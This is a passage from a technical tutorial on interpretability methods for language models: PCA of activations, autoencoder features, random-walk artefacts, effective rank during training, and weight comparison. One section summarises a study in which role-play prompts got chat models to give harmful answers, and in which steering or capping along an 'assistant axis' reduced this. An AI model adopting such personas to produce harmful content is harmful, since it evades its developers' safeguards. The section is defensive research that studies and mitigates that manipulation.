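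If $F$ has two equal positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, the feature has the same value all the way around a circle. A linear feature would pick out only one side of the circle. Unequal positive eigenvalues stretch the circle into an ellipse, and eigenvalues of opposite sign give a hyperbola. But $xx^\top$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so these features can't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

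Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied this to the 800-million-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5. When they built each feature from a limited number of directions, five dimensions captured most features well. In one feature, uses of "drug" lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Without the limit, most features used nearly all the available dimensions, so the simple shapes depend partly on the limit.

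Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty shared just 15 to 50% of their individual features, but the spaces spanned by all their features overlapped by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Interpreting the space is therefore safer than interpreting a particular feature. Dooms and colleagues have not yet removed these features from the model to test whether it uses them.

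## Interpreting the principal components of activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and simpler way to describe activations than a bilinear autoencoder. It finds the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. It needs no training and works on any model. But the components depend heavily on which activations a researcher collects and how the researcher prepares them, and some of the most striking patterns also appear in pure noise.

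### Preparing the activations

The principal components of $N$ activation vectors with mean $\mu$ are the right singular vectors $v_k$ of the matrix whose rows are the activations minus $\mu$. The variance along $v_k$ is $\sigma_k^2/N$, where $\sigma_k$ is the corresponding singular value. An activation $x$ has the score $v_k \cdot (x - \mu)$ on component $k$.

Subtracting the mean can change which direction is the first principal component. For example, the four activation vectors $(10,2)$, $(10,-2)$, $(11,0)$ and $(9,0)$ have mean $(10,0)$. Their variance is 0.5 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second, so the first component lies along the second coordinate and explains 80% of the variance. Without centring, the average squares are 100.5 and 2. The first component then lies along the first coordinate and appears to explain 98% of the variance, but it only describes the mean.

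One huge coordinate can cause the same problem even after centring. If we add a third coordinate that is 40 for the last vector and 0 for the others, its variance is 300. The first component then lies within two degrees of that coordinate's axis, accounts for 99% of the variance, and separates the last vector from the other three. Language models often have a few coordinates like this, with enormous values at the first token of a text.

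Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation doesn't stop a single extreme vector from dominating the first component. In the example, that component becomes an equal mixture of the first and third coordinates, and the last vector still has the most extreme score. Standardising can also erase a real result, as in the original two-coordinate example, where it makes both variances 1 and no direction stands out. In the residual stream, it also makes the components depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. It is usually better to leave out the first token, look for single vectors with extreme scores, and report whether the components change without them. Leaving out the last vector in the example makes the second coordinate the first component again, with 92% of the variance.

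The choice of tokens determines what kind of variation PCA can find. If we use every token, differences between individual words may dominate. Averaging activations over a whole answer removes much of that variation, but also hides changes within the answer. Middle layers are a common starting point for abstract properties, because early layers stay close to the input words and late layers are close to the model's prediction. The neighbouring layers are worth checking too.

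If the exact variances matter, there should be many more samples than dimensions. For example, if the activations are independent noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the first component of 1,000 samples would have an apparent variance of about 9, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 100,000 samples, it would still be about 1.4.

More samples don't help if a single covariance matrix describes the data poorly. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own mean and ten local directions, using 100 million activations for each fit. One region covered films, with directions that separated genres, while another covered the word "National" in different contexts. PCA on the whole dataset could easily miss directions that matter in only one region.

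### Naming a component

Researchers usually name a component by reading the texts with the highest and lowest scores and describing both ends. Shafran and colleagues took the 12 most extreme contexts at each end of a local direction and labelled the two ends separately. Their annotators, both human and AI, rarely chose "no pattern". The directions may have had clear patterns, but labelling random directions from the same subspace would be a useful control, as it is for singular vectors.

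A researcher should also be able to use a component's name to predict how new texts will score on it. If the name is "formality", they can write formal and informal versions of new texts and check whether the scores differ as expected. They can then move activations along the component to test whether the model uses it. A component that passes both tests may still combine several features, because principal components are perpendicular to each other and so can't match every feature in superposition.

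### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to study how chat models represent the characters they play. Developers train these models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a user can ask them to play a pirate or a lawyer instead. The study covered Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and to write five system prompts for each. A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Because the questions were the same, differences between roles were less likely to come from the topic.

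Another language model judged whether each response fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all response tokens, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. Each average required at least ten responses. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA.

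The number of components needed to account for 70% of the variance, a simpler measure than the effective rank, was only 4 to 19. For 400 vectors of independent noise in 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream, it would be about 240. But the role components explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in the models' replies to ordinary chat messages. They describe differences between characters, which are a small part of what the activations represent.

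The first component had roles like "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" at one end and "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" at the other. Roles had almost the same arrangement along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components were less consistent across models. The second ran roughly from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

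Lu and colleagues then checked where the models' default responses fell on each component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. This is good evidence for the name, because they computed the components from the role vectors alone.

The component may still partly reflect writing style, since a bard and a consultant use different words and the researchers averaged activations over those words. They also found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, and concluded that the components probably come from pretraining. But they gave the base model responses written by the trained version. Both models therefore processed the same texts, and differences between those texts could have produced similar components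 in both.

For most of their experiments, the researchers replaced the first component with a more direct measure, which they called the assistant axis: the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions can't be assumed to be interchangeable. The researchers found them about equally effective in interventions, but recommend the difference vector for other models because the first component might represent something else there.

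To test whether the axis causally affects behavior, they added multiples of it to the residual stream at every token. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI when given a role. Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Llama took on human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often took on non-human ones. Very strong steering often produced mystical or poetic prose.

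Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to manipulate. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character who would answer it. Without steering, 65 to 89% of these prompts drew harmful responses, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions asked without a character. Steering significantly reduced the harmful responses, mostly replacing them with harmless answers rather than refusals.

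They also tried intervening only when an activation had moved too far from the assistant. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest component allowed along it, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\, 0).$$

With $\tau = 2$, the method adds $3v$ to an activation whose component is $-1$ and leaves one whose component is 5 unchanged. Applying it to 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these evaluations, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

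The axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how harmful it is. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, across many roles, position on the axis in one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52. A monitor based on the axis could therefore give useful warnings, but it would need other evidence to tell a harmless character from a dangerous one.

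### High variance and importance

The first principal component of a set of role vectors affected behaviour, but PCA selects directions by variance, not by their effect on behaviour. A direction with little variance can still matter if later layers amplify it, and large variance can make up for a small gain.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed that trained networks can give two features very unequal variance even when they compute both equally well. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to answer an easy question, whether a particular input was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

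*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later account, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components.

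The hard feature's direction still controlled the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, and added multiples of it to the layer's activations. They could flip every answer to one question without changing any answers to the other, except with extremely large changes along the hard direction. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change than flipping the easy ones, so the output was more sensitive to changes along the low-variance direction.

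Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand reduced the imbalance. The network can also compute the hard feature in several ways that use different intermediate results, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs.

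Variance also depended on how common a feature was in the training data and, in transformers, on how early it had to appear in the output. The bias towards simple features had exceptions. Some image networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained with both dropout and the Adam optimizer sometimes represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. Variance therefore can't be converted into importance with a simple correction.

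Activations can also vary greatly along a direction without affecting the output. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use only two directions of its final hidden layer, so variation along every other direction has no effect on its answers. They also warn that causal tests can leave an explanation incomplete. If researchers use PCA to choose which directions to test, a successful intervention shows that those directions matter, but not that the untested ones don't. It also helps to remove everything except the components named in the explanation and measure performance on both difficult and typical cases.

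### Why components look like waves

The vectors in a PCA often have a natural order, such as months, layers or training steps. Their scores tend to rise and fall like waves along that order, and plots of one component against another show arcs, circles or spirals. The reason is easier to see from the $N \times N$ matrix $G$ of dot products between the centred vectors. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a factor of $N$, and its eigenvectors give the vectors' scores on each component, up to scale.

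Suppose a model represents the four seasons so that each centred vector has a dot product of 3 with itself, $-0.5$ with its neighbours and $-2$ with the opposite season:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.5 & -2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 3 & -0.5 & -2 \\ -2 & -0.5 & 3 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -2 & -0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$ both have eigenvalue 5. Together they account for 10 of the 12 units of variance, and plotting one against the other puts the seasons in order around a circle. The eigenvector $(1,-1,1,-1)$, a faster wave, has eigenvalue 2, and the constant vector has eigenvalue 0 because of the centring.

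The same thing happens whenever the dot product depends only on the distance between two positions. If $G_{st} = c(s-t)$ on a ring, then

$$\sum_t c(s-t)\, e^{i\omega t} = \Big(\sum_m c(m)\, e^{-i\omega m}\Big)\, e^{i\omega s}.$$

The matrix only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. These waves are called Fourier modes, and on a ring of $N$ positions $\omega$ must be a multiple of $2\pi/N$ so that the wave's ends meet. The cosine and sine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, so they form a circle.

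A circle in the principal components can reflect a real symmetry in the task. Addition modulo a number wraps around, as hours do on a clock. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) describes a network that learned this task by arranging its number embeddings in a circle. The network averages the vectors of the two numbers, and the answer depends on which slice of the plane the average falls in. Days of the week and months wrap around too, so a circle would be a sensible way to represent them.

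### Random walks and phantom oscillations

Waves also appear when the order has no cycle and the data have no pattern. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components when the walk is long but has many more dimensions than steps. The share of the variance on component $k$ is

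$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

or about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The score on component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$.

The result is so regular because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, whichever random steps occurred. The first component falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other, while the second falls and then rises again. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

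This makes it risky to interpret a PCA plot of training. A random walk also produces an arch, so an arch does not by itself show that a model learned one solution and then turned towards another. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction and is long enough, its first component will lie along the drift, while the others behave as before. The component variances from training ResNet-50, a large image network, resembled those of a random walk with drift.

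The same problem can occur across layers, since each layer adds an update to the residual stream. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes a near mistake of this kind. One component developed steadily with depth, and another peaked in the middle layers and then returned to its starting level. The first two principal components of a random walk have the same shapes.

Smoothness alone can be enough. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Shinn (2023) on "phantom oscillations", which are wave-shaped components of data that don't oscillate. They arise when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when similar signals start at slightly different times. The second case follows from a short calculation. If every signal is the same bump $f(t)$ with a small delay $\delta$, then

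$$f(t-\delta) \approx f(t) - \delta f'(t) + \tfrac12 \delta^2 f''(t).$$

If the delays are small and vary evenly around zero, centring removes most of $f$, and the first component follows the slope $f'$. The slope is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. The next component looks roughly like $f''$, which has three regions of alternating sign. The same could happen with a feature that becomes active a few tokens earlier in some texts than in others.

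### Telling real cycles from artefacts

The eigenvalues and frequencies provide the first clues.

| | Random walk | Evenly spaced ring |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Falls as $1/k^2$ | Comes in equal pairs |
| Frequency | Different for each component | Shared by the two components of a pair |
| Plot of the first two components | Open arch | Closed circle, if they form a pair |
| First and last items | Far apart | Neighbours |

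For months, the test in the last row is whether December is next to January. Real data will match either column only roughly. A strong high-frequency wave is also harder to explain by smoothness, which favours slow waves. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the embeddings of proton numbers formed a spiral, with a split between odd and even numbers. Smoothness could help explain the ordering along the spiral, but not the split.

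Preserving smoothness in the baseline for a significance test takes some care. Shuffling the order of whole vectors doesn't change the components, because the covariance matrix doesn't depend on order. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness, so even a random walk would appear highly significant by comparison. For a path through training or layers, it is better to shuffle the steps between successive vectors and add them up again, which keeps the start, the end and the size of every step. If the same arch appears after this shuffling, it is not evidence of distinct stages.

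Comparing a component with known reference points can show what it represents when its shape alone can't. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples. A model could use a general method that works for new rules, or memorise the rules in its training data. The researchers ran PCA on the models' predictions throughout training, then plotted the predictions of both ideal solutions on the same components, without having used them to compute those components. With an intermediate number of training rules, the models' paths bent towards the general solution before moving to the memorised one. The models' error on new rules also fell and then rose, which supports this interpretation without relying on PCA.

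Measuring how well a model performs with only its top components is a weaker test of whether a wave is real. A few slow waves can approximate almost any smooth curve, so the model would often still perform well even if it didn't use them as waves. With this test, Kitouni and colleagues recovered most of their model's performance from a small number of components, which they took as evidence that the components were meaningful.

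In other experiments, they fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its dimensions directly. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, while increasing its radius made the downward curves in the predictions sharper. For a circle of months, the equivalent experiment would be to rotate the vector for January by a quarter turn within the plane and ask the model which month comes next. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from February to May.

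## Tracking representations in training by their covariance spectrum

Principal components are hard to follow through training because they can rotate between checkpoints even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are easier to compare because rotating the activations doesn't change them. The eigenvalues show how evenly the variance is spread across directions, but not what any direction represents.

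### Effective rank and the decay exponent

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ the share of the variance along direction $i$. The effective rank is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. If $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none, $r = k$. For four directions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is $0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$ and the effective rank is $e^{0.94} \approx 2.6$. The ordinary rank is 4, and would still be 4 if each of the three small shares were one in a million.

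Some researchers use the singular values of the centred activation matrix in this formula instead of the eigenvalues. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so their shares are more even. With them, the same example gives 3.6. Another common measure, the participation ratio $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, gives 1.9. Numbers from different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

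The decay exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall, assuming $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. A plot of $\ln \lambda_i$ against $\ln i$ is then a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. If the 200th eigenvalue is half the 100th, the exponent between them is 1, and if it is a quarter, the exponent is 2. A larger $\alpha$ means more concentrated variance. The heavy-tailed exponents fitted to weight spectra describe the density of eigenvalues instead, so a larger one means less concentration.

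For 1,000 directions that follow the power law exactly, the effective rank is about 180 when $\alpha = 1$ and about 18 when $\alpha = 1.5$. With 4,000 directions and $\alpha = 1$, it is about 425, so the exponent is more useful for comparing models of different widths.

As with weight spectra, the fitted exponent depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-0.5}$ up to rank 100 and as $i^{-1.5}$ from there to rank 1,000. A fit to the first 100 gives 0.5 and a fit to the rest gives 1.5. A fit to all 1,000 mostly reflects the second part, which contains 900 of them. It is best to choose the range of ranks to fit before comparing any runs.

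### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, applied both measures to checkpoints of two families of open language models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). For their main results, they ran 15,000 text sequences of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and took the last layer's activation at the final token of each sequence.

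The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, when the models mostly produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, and later fell as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. Li and colleagues call these phases warmup (collapse), entropy-seeking (expansion) and compression-seeking (compression). The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and with other datasets, sample sizes and sequence lengths. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model seems to have gone through further expansion and compression late in training, so there may not always be three phases.

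Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model to relate the phases to what Pythia learns. The ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed it there. Their memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models give to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. About 89% of the matching stretches were five tokens or shorter, so a high score mainly means a model reproduces short-range word statistics.

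The score rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models first learn short phrases and later to use longer context. But TriviaQA also tests how many facts a model knows, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned to use longer context.

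In each of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank across checkpoints, with coefficients between $-0.62$ and $-0.89$. These correlations are easy to overvalue, because many quantities that drift during training will correlate with accuracy. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

They also found a possible mechanism in a small linear classifier, which went through all three phases when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in language models, where tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions. The common classes separated first, and the space expanded as the classifier became more confident about them. The rare classes then had to reuse existing directions, and most of the new information went into the dominant direction. Compression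 disappeared when the researchers removed either condition or replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, with squared error.

Their theory explains only part of this. They prove that each singular value of the features changes at a rate proportional to its own size, $\dot\sigma_i = g_i \sigma_i$. If $g_i$ is the same for two singular values of 2 and 1, they might both grow by half, to 3 and 1.5, which leaves their shares of the total and the effective rank unchanged. Compression also requires $g_i$ to be larger for the dominant directions.

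### Opposite changes after pretraining

Li and colleagues then followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three further stages of training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and rose again during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program confirmed were correct.

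The fall coincided with a loss of variety. On competition mathematics problems, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before it when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but worse when allowed 256. We would expect this if reinforcement learning made the model repeat its most successful approaches and abandon the rarer ones.

The evidence about supervised fine-tuning is less direct. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 model on one set of conversations. Checkpoints from later in pretraining reached a lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, but their loss on a second set levelled off or got slightly worse. Their win rate against versions fine-tuned on the second set fell from 14% to 9%. The researchers associate this greater sensitivity to the tuning data with higher effective rank, but the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which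 changes much more than effective rank. And since Tülu went through the three stages once, in a fixed order, we can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of its place in the sequence.

### Different spectra at the same loss

Two models can have the same loss and different spectra. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained families of GPT-style models. Each family used one architecture and several batch sizes, where batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each weight update. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and compared the runs at the same validation loss.

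The covariance spectra still differed systematically between batch sizes. As a control, they repeated one setting with different random seeds, and the spectra of those runs were much closer to each other than to those of runs with other batch sizes. The effect also appeared with the standard Adam optimizer, but it was stronger with Muon, a newer optimizer that most of their models used.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on formal symbols before training them on English. A model that started with logical derivations and one that started with bracket languages ended with the same perplexity, 11.074. But the logic model had a lower effective rank later in training and scored 87.4% on a set of 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the bracket model. There was only one full run of each kind, so part of the difference could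 be chance.

### Predicting efficiency from the early tail

Liu and colleagues also measured the decay exponent early in training, after the same number of tokens in each run they compared. They used ranks 100 to 200 for models with 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36 layers, and 400 to 800 for 48 layers. They reasoned that larger models learn more directions, so the part of the spectrum they have yet to learn begins at a higher rank.

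They then scored each run by dividing the number of tokens it needed to reach the target loss by the lowest number in its family. A run that needs 6 billion tokens when the best needs 5 billion scores 1.2. Runs with a flatter early tail generally needed fewer tokens. The rank correlation between the exponent and this score, averaged over families, was 0.97 at 12 layers and 0.95 at 36 and 48 layers.

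Liu and colleagues prove a version of this relationship in a simplified model of learning. If two runs have made equal progress on the feature at a particular rank, the one with the flatter tail needs fewer tokens to learn the features beyond it. This does not conflict with the correlations in Pythia and OLMo-2, where accuracy was higher at checkpoints with steeper spectra, because those correlations are across checkpoints of the same run. Liu and colleagues compare different runs at the same early point in training.

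The correlations are high, but they come from small groups of runs. The 12-layer families had at most six batch sizes, and the main 36-layer comparison had four. Four runs would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24, so the agreement across families is more convincing than the result for any one family.

To plot the families together, Liu and colleagues rescaled the exponents so that the lowest in each family became 0 and the highest became 1. The rescaling keeps the order within each family, but the correlation of 0.93 across all the 12-layer families depends on it. A raw exponent of 0.9 could be the best value in one family and the worst in another. Someone using the method would therefore have to start a run at every batch size, measure the exponent of each, and continue the run with the flattest spectrum. The loss at the same early point might give an equally good ranking,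 which would be worth checking.

The correlation also depends on the layer. In the 36-layer models, the deepest layer measured gave the strongest correlation, while early and middle layers gave correlations that were weak or inconsistent in sign. A researcher with a new architecture would need to test the choice of layer and window on small models first.

Liu and colleagues also used spectra to examine why changes to an architecture helped. Giving the model separate embedding and unembedding matrices clearly changed the leading eigenvalues of the activations. Restricting attention to a sliding window mainly changed the spectrum of the gradients, which determine the weight updates. Some later changes had little effect on either spectrum and mostly made training run faster. These findings are descriptive and don't isolate the effect of each change, because the researchers added the changes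 one after another in a single sequence.

### What a change in effective rank can show

A change in effective rank does not show which directions changed or whether the model uses them. Li and colleagues removed either the leading covariance directions or all the others from several models' representations, then measured accuracy on SciQ.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
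|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

SciQ has four options per question, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full spectrum, and that this justifies measures such as effective rank that use every eigenvalue. The poor results with only ten directions are not very surprising, because ten random directions would probably do badly too. Removing the ten directions with the most variance did almost no harm, which is more informative.

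That result also shows a weakness of effective rank, which depends most on the directions with the largest shares. In the example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, deleting the first direction would raise the effective rank from 2.6 to 3. A similar change in a real model could leave its accuracy the same.

Training settings can also produce a misleading correlation between effective rank and performance, even after a partial correction. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the size, amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. The effective rank of the final-layer activations had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss, so models with a higher effective rank tended to be worse. Adjusting only for a fitted scaling law in size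 and data left a correlation of 0.73. After controlling for all the training settings, the correlation was $-0.12$, too weak to distinguish from zero. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and data explained less than 1% more of the variance in loss.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the final activations hardly changed with batch size, whereas Liu and colleagues found clear differences in the spectra. Both findings can be true because the effective rank can miss changes in part of the spectrum. In an exact power law with $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 directions, ranks 100 to 200 contain only about 9% of the variance, so the slope there can change with little effect on the effective rank. The two groups also used different optimizers for most of their models.

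### Sample size and choice of tokens

Too few samples make the dimension look smaller than it is. The reason is easiest to see for the participation ratio. Suppose $N$ centred activation vectors $x_i$ all have length one. Their participation ratio is then the reciprocal of

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

The $N$ terms that pair a vector with itself all equal 1, and together they add $1/N$. The other terms average $1/D$, where $D$ is the true participation ratio. The measured value $\hat D$ therefore satisfies

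$$\frac{1}{\hat D} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D}.$$

If the true value is 100, 100 samples give about 50 and 1,000 samples give about 91. If the true value is 1,000, 1,000 samples give only 500. The bias is greater when the true value is higher, so a small sample makes a real expansion look weaker than it is.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive this relationship and add a term for experiments that record only some of the neurons. Their corrected estimator leaves out the terms that use the same sample twice. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, although it had roughly the right shape across layers. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

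Their correction doesn't apply to effective rank, which has a similar bias. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, activations that vary equally in 4,096 directions would have a measured effective rank of about 3,570 with 15,000 samples and 885 with 1,000. Li and colleagues therefore used enough samples in their main experiments that this bias is unlikely to explain a two- or threefold expansion.

Noise has the opposite effect when each vector is an average, such as a token's mean activation over several contexts. If ten directions have variance 1 and the other 990 have none, the participation ratio is 10, and adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises it to 39. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and compute the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves. The noise in one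 half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels on average.

The extreme tokens that distort principal components also lower the effective rank. If the activations vary equally along 100 directions, but one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times the usual length in some other direction, the effective rank falls from 100 to about 2. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped the first few tokens of each document, and any others with unusually large activations, before measuring the spectrum.

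Effective rank also depends on the type of input. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. Before this training, its average effective rank across layers was about 165 on text but about 50 on time series. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same texts and token positions.

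### Later evidence for the three phases

Studies from 2026 support the expansion and compression phases better than the initial collapse. Cheng and colleagues found that effective rank rose early in training on English text and fell later, though the timing and size of the change varied between layers. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports an expansion followed by slow compression in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using a measure from information theory. This result supports the description of that model but does not come from an independent training run. Liu and colleagues saw all three phases in small-batch runs, but they treat this as secondary evidence because seeing the phases depended heavily on how they aligned the measurements.

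Roger and colleagues give the clearest later example of a collapse. When they trained a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-0.6B on time series, its effective rank fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps, and they describe an expansion afterwards. The pretrained version's effective rank instead declined gradually from 50 to 27, with increases in its middle layers. It may not have collapsed because pretraining had already produced a compact representation.

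The collapse may also depend on the size of the initial weights. Song and colleagues examined 156 untrained networks and found that small initial weights usually led to few dimensions in the deeper layers, while large ones usually led to many. A network that starts with few dimensions has fewer to lose. The collapse is also easy to miss, since it took only 500 steps in the time-series model and Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000.

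## Comparing the weights of two checkpoints

Comparing the weights of two checkpoints shows which weights changed during training. Covariance spectra can show that the model's representations changed, but not which weights did. Comparing weights also requires no data, which is useful because developers often publish a model's weights without its training data.

### Two ways to measure the change

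Let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be the same weight matrix before and after training. One method takes the SVD of the difference, $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$, so each term of the SVD gives an input direction for which the output changed, the output direction of that change, and a gain. The other method computes the SVD of each matrix separately, then matches each new singular vector to the old one with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

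Matching vectors can give a very misleading answer when two singular values are close. Take

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 5.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have singular values 5.01 and 4.99. Their difference has two singular values of 0.014, so no output changes by more than 0.3% of its length. But the old singular vectors lie along the axes and the new ones lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the highest cosine between each new vector and an old one is 0.71. This is the lowest possible in two dimensions, and taken alone it suggests that training replaced both vectors.

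This happens because, as before, singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The problem is worse for larger groups of near-equal values. For example, a new vector that mixes 16 old ones equally has a cosine of only 0.25 with each. Comparing subspaces instead of individual vectors avoids this.

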